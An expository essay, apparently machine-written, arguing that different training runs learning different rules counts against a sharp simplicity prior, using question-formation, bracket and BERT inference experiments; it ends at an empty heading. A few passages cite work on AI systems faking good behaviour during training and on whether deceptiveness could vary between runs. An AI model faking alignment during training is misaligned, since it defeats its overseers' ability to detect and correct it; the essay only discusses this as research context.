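# Seed-to-seed variation in learned rules as evidence against a sharp simplicity prior

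## Random seeds, ambiguous training data and simplicity priors

A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them until the network's answers match a set of examples. The examples usually arrive in random order too, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights. The two networks may score equally well on an ordinary test and still give different answers to a kind of input that the examples left out. A common explanation of why neural networks work is that training favours simple rules over complicated ones. If it favoured them very strongly, runs on the same data ought to learn the same rule, but some learn different rules.

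### Two rules for one set of questions

English yes/no questions are a small, clear example. A speaker turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question, because "does" is both the first auxiliary in the sentence and the auxiliary of the main clause. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, and finding it takes some grasp of the sentence's syntax tree, the branching structure that groups words into phrases.

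The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" because the clause about singing puts another auxiliary before the main one. The linear rule yields "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical, and the hierarchical rule yields "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) use these sentences to illustrate the task in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. The task draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children rarely hear sentences that would decide between the rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one.

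In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) put neural networks in the same position as the child. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar with 75 words and trained each network on two tasks, turning a statement into a question and copying it unchanged. The question examples included only statements on which the two rules agree. The copying examples also included statements of the "who doesn't sing" type, so the networks saw that structure in training but never saw the matching question. Such training data are ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also applies the term to single sentences, calling the first unicorn sentence ambiguous and the second unambiguous.

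An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, so here it contains only ambiguous questions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source, here the questions on which the rules disagree. By convention the hierarchical answer counts as correct, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both tests, and one that follows the linear rule scores 100% ID and 0% OOD. Choosing between the two auxiliaries at random would give an OOD score of about 50%, so a score of 0% means that the network picked the first auxiliary every time.

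In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared 79 Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that differed essentially only in their random seed. All 79 were perfect on the in-distribution (ID) test, but on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test they split into a low-scoring cluster and a high-scoring one.

Here, a "rule" is a description that predicts a network's answers on all inputs of a given kind, including kinds it did not see in training. The network need not contain a corresponding instruction. A heuristic is a rule that relies on a surface cue and fails when that cue doesn't match the right answer. The linear rule for English questions is a heuristic that relies on word order.

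### What the seed changes

Computers make "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. When researchers train a network from scratch, the seed fixes the initial value of every weight and the order of the training examples. When only the seed changed, one of the older recurrent designs that McCoy and colleagues tried scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on the OOD questions.

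In a second task, Li and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of training examples separately. The network judged strings of brackets, and the training data fit both "as many closing brackets as opening ones" and "properly nested". They combined five seeds for the weights with three for the order. Neither affected ID accuracy, but changing either one often moved OOD accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the extreme case by more than ninety. The two had about equal influence overall.

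The random seed determines much less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. In fine-tuning, researchers take a network already pretrained on a large body of text, add a new final layer called a classifier, and train the whole network a little further on a specific task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed. They conjectured that the results would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too, which seems likely, since pretraining also involves random choices.

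### Priors, posteriors and complexity

Data alone cannot determine how a learner treats new cases. McCoy and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that a blue triangle is a "blick". The learner could conclude that the word means "triangle" or "blue object", because the example fits both. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one conclusion over the other. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define a network's inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions it finds.

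One way to make a network's inductive bias precise is to look at the network before any training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, define the prior over functions as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

θ is the full set of weights, p(θ) is the distribution of initial weights, and N(θ) is the function the network computes with weights θ. The bracketed term equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the share of random draws that give f.

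The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training set S and rescaled to sum to one. For a function that fits, P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose that among a million random networks, three follow the linear rule, one follows the hierarchical rule, and no others fit the data. The posterior would then be 75% linear and 25% hierarchical, although both rules are extremely rare under the prior.

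An enormous number of functions normally fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues studied a toy problem with only 128 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Training on 64 of them still leaves 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) functions that agree with every training example. The networks they trained from different initial weights learned many different ones.

Claiming that a prior favours simple functions requires a measure of simplicity. The usual theoretical choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that computes f. A function that always outputs "no" has a very short program, while a function whose 128 outputs follow no pattern needs a program that more or less lists them. No procedure can compute K(f) in general, so experiments use a stand-in. Mingard and colleagues wrote each function's outputs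 as a string of zeros and ones and measured how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

A simplicity prior gives simpler functions more probability. In the classic version, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, a program's probability decays exponentially with its length (*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2026). A simplicity prior is sharp if it is so steep that nearly every run should learn the simplest rule that fits the training data. Some variation between runs is unsurprising under a shallower prior, which makes simple rules only somewhat more likely.

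### The argument and its premises

The case against a sharp simplicity prior runs as follows.

1. The training data are ambiguous: at least two rules fit them equally well.
2. One of those rules is simpler than the others by a clear margin.
3. The network has a sharp simplicity prior, so its posterior gives nearly all the probability to the simplest rule that fits.
4. Runs that differ only in seed share that prior and the same data, and hence the same posterior.
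5. Training finds each function about as often as the posterior predicts.
6. Nearly every run should therefore learn the same rule.
7. A substantial share of runs learn a different one.

Statement 6 follows from the five before it, and statement 7 contradicts it, so at least one of the five is false. The argument is that the false one is the sharp prior, and anyone who wants to keep that prior has to reject another of the five. One stray run in a hundred would be only weak evidence against the prior, since the prediction allows a few exceptions. The number of exceptions it allows depends on how steep the prior is and how much the rules differ in complexity.

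The safest of the premises is that runs share a prior, because by design they all draw their initial weights from the same distribution. A particular draw may tilt its run towards one rule, but the prior describes the whole population of draws. Fine-tuned runs also share a prior, but it centres on the pretrained weights, so measurements on purely random networks do not carry over to them directly.

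The gap in complexity is hard to establish, even though "Move the first auxiliary" seems shorter than a rule about syntax trees. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model has to predict every word in its training data, not only the auxiliary at the front of a question. The comparison should therefore be between how simply each grammar accounts for the whole data set. They tested this on a simpler task, in which a verb agrees either with its subject (hierarchical) or with the nearest noun (linear). They wrote a grammar of each kind and scored each on simplicity and fit combined.

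On a varied data set with 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar had a much higher log-posterior than the linear one (−1006 against −1235). The linear grammar fitted the data slightly better but needed 63 production rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar. On a data set with only 12 sentence types, a cruder grammar that lets any word category follow any other scored higher than both. Transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained on the varied set generalised hierarchically, and those trained on the small set showed no preference, much as a simplicity prior would predict.

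So the linear rule may not be the simpler one. The argument holds whichever rule is simpler, provided the gap is clear, because only a near-tie would explain a split between seeds under a sharp simplicity prior. But Ahuja and colleagues did not score grammars for question formation, which involves pairs of sentences and would need a more complex kind of grammar. Their own five seeds disagreed on that task, with some reaching 100% out-of-distribution accuracy and others less, for an average of about 75%. On the bracket task, Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is supposed to encourage simplicity, pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule and one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. They conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings.

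The training data may also not be truly ambiguous. The question examples are ambiguous by construction, but the copying examples contain the structure that separates the two rules, and a network that learns to predict those sentences word by word may get indirect help in learning the hierarchical rule. The two named rules are also not the only candidates. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that networks trained on speech addressed to children most often preferred a hybrid rule, which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. Applied to the unicorn sentence, this rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most of these experiments check only the first word of the question, so they would classify such a network as following the linear rule.

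On the bracket task, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay classified OOD strings by the first bracket alone, a heuristic that fails on half of the negative training examples. These networks had stopped relying on the heuristic for familiar strings but went back to it for unfamiliar ones. Because they treat the two kinds of string differently, a fair comparison of complexity has to count the complete function, covering both.

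The remaining premise, that training samples from the posterior, links a fact about random networks to a prediction about trained ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, counted how often each function appeared, and compared the counts with an estimate of the posterior. The two agreed closely, with smaller differences that depended on training settings. This support for the premise is limited because they identified each function by its answers on an ordinary test set and stopped most runs as soon as the training error reached zero. Qin and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, and in some of their runs OOD accuracy was still fluctuating long after ID accuracy had settled.

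Training could depart from the posterior if chance events early on have lasting effects. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process, and lists variation across seeds as one sign of it. If path dependence is low, one can reason about a network in terms of priors and updates and ignore the order of events. But when it is high, a rule learned early can block a simpler rule that the network would otherwise have found later. The essay's practical question is whether a property such as deceptiveness could differ between two runs of the same training process.

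McCoy, Min and Linzen interpret their BERT results in a way that is less compatible with a sharp prior. They suggest that the loss surface, which assigns every setting of the weights its error on the training data, has many low points that are equally attractive to a learner with weak inductive biases, so where a run ends up depends more or less arbitrarily on the seed. Both accounts predict that runs with different seeds will learn different rules. Counting how many runs followed each rule therefore can't distinguish the accounts, which would take evidence about the prior itself or about the route that training takes.

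## What a simplicity prior predicts about repeated training runs

A simplicity prior allows a few stray runs, and a short calculation gives the number. The usual formula for such a prior is exponential:

P(f) = 2^(−aK(f)) / Z

K(f) is the complexity of the function f in bits, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and a sets how steep the prior is. At a = 0 every function is equally likely. At a = 1 each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, which gives the universal prior of Solomonoff's theory. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use that prior in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

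### From a gap in bits to a share of runs

Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well, and the more complex one needs d extra bits. Restricting the prior to functions that fit multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds for the simpler rule stay at

2^(−aK) / 2^(−a(K + d)) = 2^(ad)

If these are the only two rules a run can learn, it learns the simpler one with probability p = 2^(ad) / (1 + 2^(ad)). Two runs with independent seeds learn the same rule with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a = 1, these probabilities are as follows.

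| Gap in bits | Odds for the simpler rule | Runs that learn it | Chance that two runs agree | Chance that any of 100 runs departs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% | 98% | 54% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 9% |

With a 1-bit gap, two runs agree only slightly more often than two coin tosses, but with a 10-bit gap, even one exception in 100 runs is unlikely. Ten bits is a very small difference between programs, since a computer normally uses eight to store a single typed character. If the complexities of rules vary as much as the lengths of ordinary programs do, most pairs of rules should differ enough to make runs practically unanimous at a = 1.

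The calculation assumes that training finds functions about as often as the posterior predicts. Whether it does may depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling of weights generally shrank as the training set grew. The calculation also depends on each training run returning a single function, whereas Solomonoff's method predicts with a weighted average over many hypotheses (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). A learner that averaged in this way might give "does" a 70% chance and "doesn't" a 30% chance as the first word of a question, and these probabilities would be the same for every seed.

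### Working back from a split to a gap

The formula also runs in reverse:

ad = log₂(p / (1 − p))

If 70 of 100 runs follow one rule and 30 follow the other, the effective gap is log₂(70/30), or about 1.2 bits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.8 bits. A 90/10 split gives 3.2 bits and a 99/1 split gives 6.6. If 7 of 10 runs follow one rule, the interval includes zero, so the runs don't establish which rule the prior favours. If all 100 runs follow the same rule, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 3%, so the gap is at least 5 bits, but the runs set no upper limit on it.

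The split between two rules across runs determines only the product ad, where a is the sharpness of the prior and d is the complexity gap between the rules. A 70/30 split gives ad ≈ 1.2, which could mean a 1.2-bit gap at a = 1 or a 120-bit gap at a = 0.01. Telling these apart requires measuring the complexity of the two rules independently of the split. The closest anyone has come so far is Ahuja and colleagues, who scored two grammars for verb agreement and found log-posteriors 229 units apart. At a = 1, a difference of that size would make the disfavored rule too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs. If gaps in grammar tasks are usually that large, a 70/30 split rules out a prior with a = 1, at least when only two rules compete.

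The two rules must also fit the data equally well, because small differences in fit add up. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) scores a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each training example. The description length is fixed, while the total length of the corrections grows with the number of examples. If the simpler rule needs an extra hundredth of a bit of correction per example, a 10-bit advantage in description length is gone after 1,000 examples. Training data that are almost ambiguous can therefore split runs between the two rules, or reverse the preference, even under a prior that strongly favours the simpler rule.

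### One simple rule against many complex ones

So far one simple rule has faced one complex rule, but complex rules are far more numerous. There are 2^K bit strings of length K, and the number of functions with complexity K grows at about the same rate. The total prior probability at complexity K is therefore roughly

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K)

At a = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If a is below 1, the total grows with complexity, and most of the probability goes to complex functions. The simplest levels dominate only if a is above 1.

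The exact universal prior is slightly steeper than this. Each of its programs must encode where it ends, which adds at most about 2 log₂ K bits, according to the bound that Goldblum and colleagues quote. The total probability at each level can therefore fall as 1/K². At that rate, the total falls to one quarter between 100 and 200 bits, while the probability of a single function falls by a factor of 2^100.

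Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat profile of this kind in randomly initialised networks. Another network, with a weaker bias, mostly produced complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

An exponential prior can favour the simplest rule over every other rule and still leave most pairs of runs in disagreement. Suppose training can produce one simple rule or any of 1,024 others, each 10 bits more complex. At a = 1, the simple rule is 1,024 times as probable as each of the others, but together they are as probable as it is. Half the runs therefore learn the simple rule, and the other half are spread across the more complex rules. The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the rules, which is about 25% here.

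An easy way to construct such a competitor is to take a rule that fits the training data and add an exception for one input left out of training. In the 128-input problem of Mingard and colleagues, with 64 inputs held out, specifying one of those inputs takes 6 bits. Each one-exception variant is therefore 1/64 as probable as the original rule, and the 64 variants together are as probable as the original. This equality is exact only if encoding the word "except" takes no extra bits. If it takes 5 bits, the variants' combined probability falls to 1/32 of the original's.

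An experimenter would probably overlook such variants, though, because a network that follows the hierarchical rule with one exception in thousands of questions still scores close to 100% and is counted as hierarchical. In practice, the experiment compares two families of functions, each made up of a rule and its near-copies. If both rules have equally many near-copies, the copies cancel out and the odds return to 2^(ad). Counting variants can reconcile the exponential prior with seed-to-seed variation only if the complex rule has many more variants than the simple one, or if there are many unrelated complex rules. In the second case, runs should scatter. Two clusters, like those that Li and colleagues found among their 79 Transformers, suggest that the networks learn rules from a few families, although a cluster of similar scores can contain more than one rule.

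Another reason to treat 2^(ad) as an idealisation is that the theory of simplicity bias in maps such as the one from weights to functions gives only an upper limit on an output's probability. This limit prevents complex outputs from being common but allows simple outputs to be rare. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), many outputs have probabilities far below 2^(−K). *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) adds that even the upper limit requires a simple map, because an arbitrarily complicated one could give any output any probability. So two equally simple rules may have very different prior probabilities, and a simple rule may be less probable than a somewhat more complex one. The upper limit alone doesn't predict, in most cases, how training runs will split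 between two fairly simple rules.

### Three priors that share a name

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith complains that talk of simplicity in this debate is often "problematically vague", both about what simplicity means and about how training selects for it. The term "simplicity prior" is used for at least three different claims about selection, which make different predictions about variation between seeds.

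The most extreme claim is that training always finds the simplest rule that fits the training data. This is the limit of the exponential prior as *a* goes to infinity. Unless rules tie exactly for simplest, every run should learn the same rule, so a reliable 70/30 split between runs refutes the claim.

A mathematical result in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* seems to support this claim. It covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly (looped networks) and store their weights at a fixed precision. As functions get more complex, the smallest total weight a network needs to compute a function f approaches a fixed multiple of K(f) / log₂ K(f). A network with the best possible balance of small error and small weights would therefore compress its training data about as well as the single most probable function under the prior with a = 1.

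However, the theorem describes the best network that exists and doesn't show that training finds it. It is also too coarse to distinguish two rules 10 bits apart, because it guarantees only that a ratio approaches 1, and at 10,000 bits a 1% error in the ratio is 100 bits.

The middle claim is that training samples from the posterior of an exponential prior with the parameter *a* near 1. The table uses this version, which counts as sharp only when the gap is about 10 bits or more and complex variants don't outweigh the simple rule. The weight-norm result doesn't carry over to this claim because it concerns finding the optimum, not sampling. The same paper finds that drawing the weights of a very large looped network independently gives either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never produce any output. It tentatively concludes that common priors over weights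 are unlikely to reproduce the universal prior in full.

People easily confuse these two claims. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compares kinds of AI system by looking at the simplest possible model of each. Carlsmith interprets this as a shortcut. On his reading, training picks models in proportion to their simplicity, and Hubinger uses the simplest model to represent its whole class. The counting argument shows that this shortcut fails when a class gets most of its probability from its many complex members. The simplest member is then a poor guide to how often training produces a model in that class.

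The mildest claim is a weak preference, where a is well below 1. At a = 0.1, a 10-bit gap yields odds of only 2 to 1. Almost any split on a single task is compatible with this, even one that favours the more complex rule, if that rule has more variants. Testing for a weak preference therefore requires many tasks. If researchers measured the gap separately for each task and plotted the log-odds of each split against it, an exponential prior would produce a straight line with slope a. If training always found the simplest rule, the plot would jump suddenly at zero, and if it had no preference, the line would be flat.

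### Simplicity depends on the language

Each of these versions relies on a gap in bits, whose size depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, proved in *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020), is usually cited to show that this dependence is limited. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another with a translator added in front, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most a constant c, the length of the translator.

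The odds depend on the difference between two complexities, so a constant that is negligible next to a huge K(f) can still matter. Changing the language can shift each complexity by up to c, so the difference can shift by up to 2c. Even if c were only 5 bits, which is unrealistically short for a translator, a 10-bit difference in one language could be anywhere from 0 to 20 bits in another, with odds between 1 to 1 and about a million to 1. Muhlstein also proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses and any choice of relative probabilities, some language produces those probabilities.

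*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses short Python programs to illustrate how simplicity depends on the choice of language. Printing zeros forever takes two lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a counter and a nested loop. In a language with the switch from zeros to ones as a basic operation, the second program could be shorter. Similarly, of the two rules for forming questions, "move the first auxiliary" is short in a language whose basic objects are word positions, and the hierarchical rule is short in one that works directly on syntax trees.

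Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, see no answer in sight to which language, if any, is the natural one for measuring simplicity. They also show that a badly chosen language can make AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior, stick to an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy's expected reward does not get too close to zero.

Defenders of universal priors, as in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), reply that the choice of prior matters only when data are scarce. The treatise adds that feeding in prior knowledge first reduces the problem. Neth objects that the reply fails for computable approximations, which don't always converge with more data. It fails more directly when the training data are ambiguous, because every example fits both rules and even a million examples leave the odds between them where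 the prior put them.

Researchers can still fix a language before they look at the results. Goldblum and colleagues did this for sequences of numbers by defining small languages in which they could calculate complexity exactly. They then found that GPT-3 produced simpler sequences with exponentially higher probability. Carlsmith suggests counting the parameters that a network uses to encode a rule, which avoids having to choose an outside language. He calls this "parameter simplicity" and contrasts it with "re-writing simplicity", the length of the code someone would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The two measures may rank the same pair of rules differently.

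If researchers choose the description language after seeing the results, no result can count against the simplicity prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that any probability distribution can be described as a simplicity bias. If each function f gets a code word of length log₂(1/P(f)), rounded up, the most probable functions have the shortest descriptions. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". In his example, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only in the sense that it is more probable. The effective gap of 1.2 bits is trivial in this sense, because it restates the 70/30 split on a logarithmic scale. It would be a prediction only if someone derived the 1.2 bits without using that split.

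### Complexity after pretraining

The pretrained weights w of a model such as BERT already encode much of English, so the complexity of a rule f learned in fine-tuning should be measured by K(f | w), which is K(f) when the program is given w as input. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that complexity should always be relative to the information already available. For example, a reader who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the string "Text of Hamlet" to reproduce the play, while other readers need a much longer string.

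Conditioning on w can shrink the gap between two rules, widen it or reverse it. If BERT's weights already contain something like a syntax tree, describing a rule that uses the tree may take only the few bits needed to refer to it. Carlsmith applies this reasoning to the goals an AI system might acquire. If a model has 2^50 concepts, pointing to one takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and he concludes that differences in simplicity between goals are plausibly very small. Whether a 50-bit difference is small depends on the simplicity prior, however. It is a small share of the model's capacity, but under an exponential prior with a = 1 it means odds of about 10^15 to 1.

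Conditional complexity is a reasonable defence of the prior as long as every run starts from the same pretrained weights w. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen did, so each rule has a single conditional complexity and the odds formula applies to the whole set. If researchers also repeat the pretraining, w changes from run to run and the complexity gap between the rules may change too. The runs could then learn different rules even if each learned the simplest rule given its own pretrained weights.

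The defence becomes empty if each run's random initial weights also count as information at hand, because whatever rule a run learns can then be called the simplest one for that run. Ebtekar and colleagues don't allow this, because they class a method that needs a particular random seed as inaccessible.

Marty and colleagues measure a rule's description length independently of the outcome it is used to predict. They train networks on growing amounts of data and add up the extra prediction error on each new batch until learning levels off, so a rule that a network learns from few examples gets a short description length. They tested this on images of handwritten digits in which the shape, the colour and a small watermark all helped to predict the label. They measured the description length for each cue on data where only that cue was informative, then used these measurements to predict how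 much training data networks would need to switch from one cue to another when the cues competed. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The values of this measure came from separate data sets, and its predictions could have been wrong. The result is therefore not trivial, even if a sceptic could object that the measure is just ease of learning and that networks unsurprisingly learn what they find easy. The method would also work for fine-tuning. Researchers could start from the pretrained weights, train on examples that support only one of the rules, and then do the same for the other rule. This would estimate the conditional gap before anyone counted how many runs on the ambiguous data had learned each rule.

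### When the two rules are tied

The remaining defence of a steep prior is that the two rules happen to be equally simple. A tie would explain an even split at any steepness, and a near-tie would explain a 70/30 split when a = 1. This explanation can be tested, because making one rule k bits more complex should multiply the odds against it by 2^(ak). If the split barely changes when one rule becomes much more complex, a tie doesn't explain it. Marty and colleagues could adjust complexity in this way by changing the number of watermark patterns a network had to memorise, and larger sets delayed the switch to the watermark, as their theory predicted.

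Near-ties should also be uncommon. At a = 1, the less common rule appears in at least 10% of runs only if the gap is below about 3.2 bits. If gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 100 bits, about three tasks in a hundred would have a gap that small. A near-tie is therefore a fair explanation for a split on one task, but a poor one for repeated splits across unrelated tasks.

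## Fine-tuning the same language model many times

The artificial grammars were ambiguous by design, so seeds might have split only because of that design. McCoy, Min and Linzen looked for a similar split in ordinary English. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on a standard collection of sentence pairs that nobody had filtered to make two rules fit.

### Three shortcuts for judging inferences

The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 such pairs, and paid crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspect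 that the workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed hypothesis. A network can therefore do well on MNLI by checking for shared words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a diagnostic test called HANS around three heuristics of this kind:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This goes wrong when "The guard thanked the poet" seems to entail "The poet thanked the guard".
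- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The guard near the poet danced" seems to entail "The poet danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its syntax tree, so "If the poet slept, the guard left" seems to entail "The poet slept".

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also overlaps, so the constituent heuristic is the narrowest. HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The heuristics give the right answer on half of the templates. On the other half, the right answer is "non-entailment", a label that merges "contradiction" and "neither". There, a network that follows the heuristics scores 0%, one that understands the sentences scores 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Unfamiliar words are a poor explanation for failure, because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used only verbs that occur at least 50 times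 in MNLI in the constructions they needed.

Their own BERT model scored 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. That result alone suggests that BERT ignores who did what to whom.

### One hundred scores

McCoy, Min and Linzen ran the same kind of fine-tuning 100 times, with three passes through MNLI each time. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

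On HANS the runs came apart, mostly on pairs where every word overlaps but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

| Construction | A false inference of this type | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The guard thanked the poet → The poet thanked the guard | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the poet thanked the cook → The cook thanked the poet | 4% | 41% | 76% |
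| Relative clause | The guard thanked the poet who the cook admired → The poet thanked the cook | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The guard thanked the poet and the cook → The poet thanked the cook | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The guard was thanked by the poet → The guard thanked the poet | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five together | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The earlier BERT model's score of 0% on swapped sentences was thus at the bottom of a wide range. McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute this variation to the loss surface having many equally attractive low points (minima). They propose using models with stronger inductive biases, or training sets that cover more of the grammar and so remove the minima whose solutions don't depend on it. They also released the weights of all 100 models, which other researchers later used to study the loss surface between them.

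"Equally attractive" minima can't be the whole explanation, because a learner with no preference among them would not lean toward the heuristics as consistently as these runs did. All 100 runs failed on passives. HANS has six categories of examples, one for each combination of heuristic and correct answer, and the runs were fairly consistent on five of them. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every run scored at least 93% in each category. Scores ranged from 1% to 14% where the subsequence heuristic fails, and from 3% to 24% where the constituent heuristic fails. Even in the sixth category, where the runs varied most, the average run gave the heuristic's answer 72% of the time.

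The category averages hide some further disagreement. On premises such as "Unless the poet slept, the guard left", where the heuristic gives the wrong conclusion that the poet slept, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%. That construction is in one of the "consistent" categories, where four lower-scoring constructions reduce the average.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to separate the shared failures from the varying ones. When the training data reward a shortcut, every network trained on them should show the same defect. A procedure can also be underspecified, meaning that it can return many different networks that do equally well on data like the training data, and those networks should differ in their defects. BERT's behaviour on passives looks like the first case and its behaviour on swapped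 sentences like the second, although both come from the same 100 runs.

### Counting rules when scores are graded

The formula from the previous section converts a split between runs into an effective gap in bits, but it applies only if each run follows one rule or the other, and most of these runs follow neither consistently. One could assign each run to the rule it follows more often, counting it as heuristic if it scores below 50% on the variable category. The mean score is 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points, so if the spread is roughly bell-shaped, only three or four runs in 100 would be assigned to the other rule. That is an effective gap of nearly 5 bits in favour of the heuristic. By this count, nearly all the runs agree, even though this is the most famous case of variation between seeds.

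The count leaves out most of the evidence, though. A sharp simplicity prior predicts that nearly all runs will learn the same rule, but not which one. It could be the heuristic, correct grammar, or the heuristic with a fixed list of exceptions. Runs that learn the same rule get the same score on a given set of sentences. The scores on swapped sentences have a standard deviation of 17 points, so the runs can't all have learned one rule, even if nearly all of them lean the same way.

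It is harder to tell how different the rules are. A run that scores 40% on swapped sentences gets 400 of 1,000 pairs right, all built from one template with different nouns and verbs. No grammatical rule separates those 400 from the other 600. The most likely explanation is that the network's scores for "entailment" and "non-entailment" are close together on such pairs, and the particular words determine which is higher. A slight shift in one internal quantity would then change the answers on hundreds of nearly identical pairs, and two networks with almost the same function could score 50 points apart. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen report that their models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability, which rules out three-way ties but not a split of 55 to 45. Comparing the probabilities across runs, instead of the final answers, would show how much of the spread comes from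 these close scores.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found that HANS answers do flip in blocks. They fine-tuned BERT and several other models with ten seeds each and split the variance of the accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Cᵢ is 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of examples. The first sum gives the variance from examples changing independently, and the second, over all pairs, gives the variance from examples changing together. The independent part made up more than half of BERT's variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS. Blocks of strongly correlated answers corresponded to the HANS sentence templates.

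This supports describing what the models learn as rules, because each run seems to treat sentences with the same construction alike. But it also means there is less evidence than the number of sentences suggests. A thousand sentences from one template amount to little more than one question asked a thousand times, so HANS is closer to a test with 30 questions than one with 30,000. Zhou and colleagues saw less instability on test sets with more varied sentences. On EQUATE, another inference test, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.66 points on the part taken from real-world text and 3.47 on the synthetic part.

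### Why stable test scores don't settle the matter

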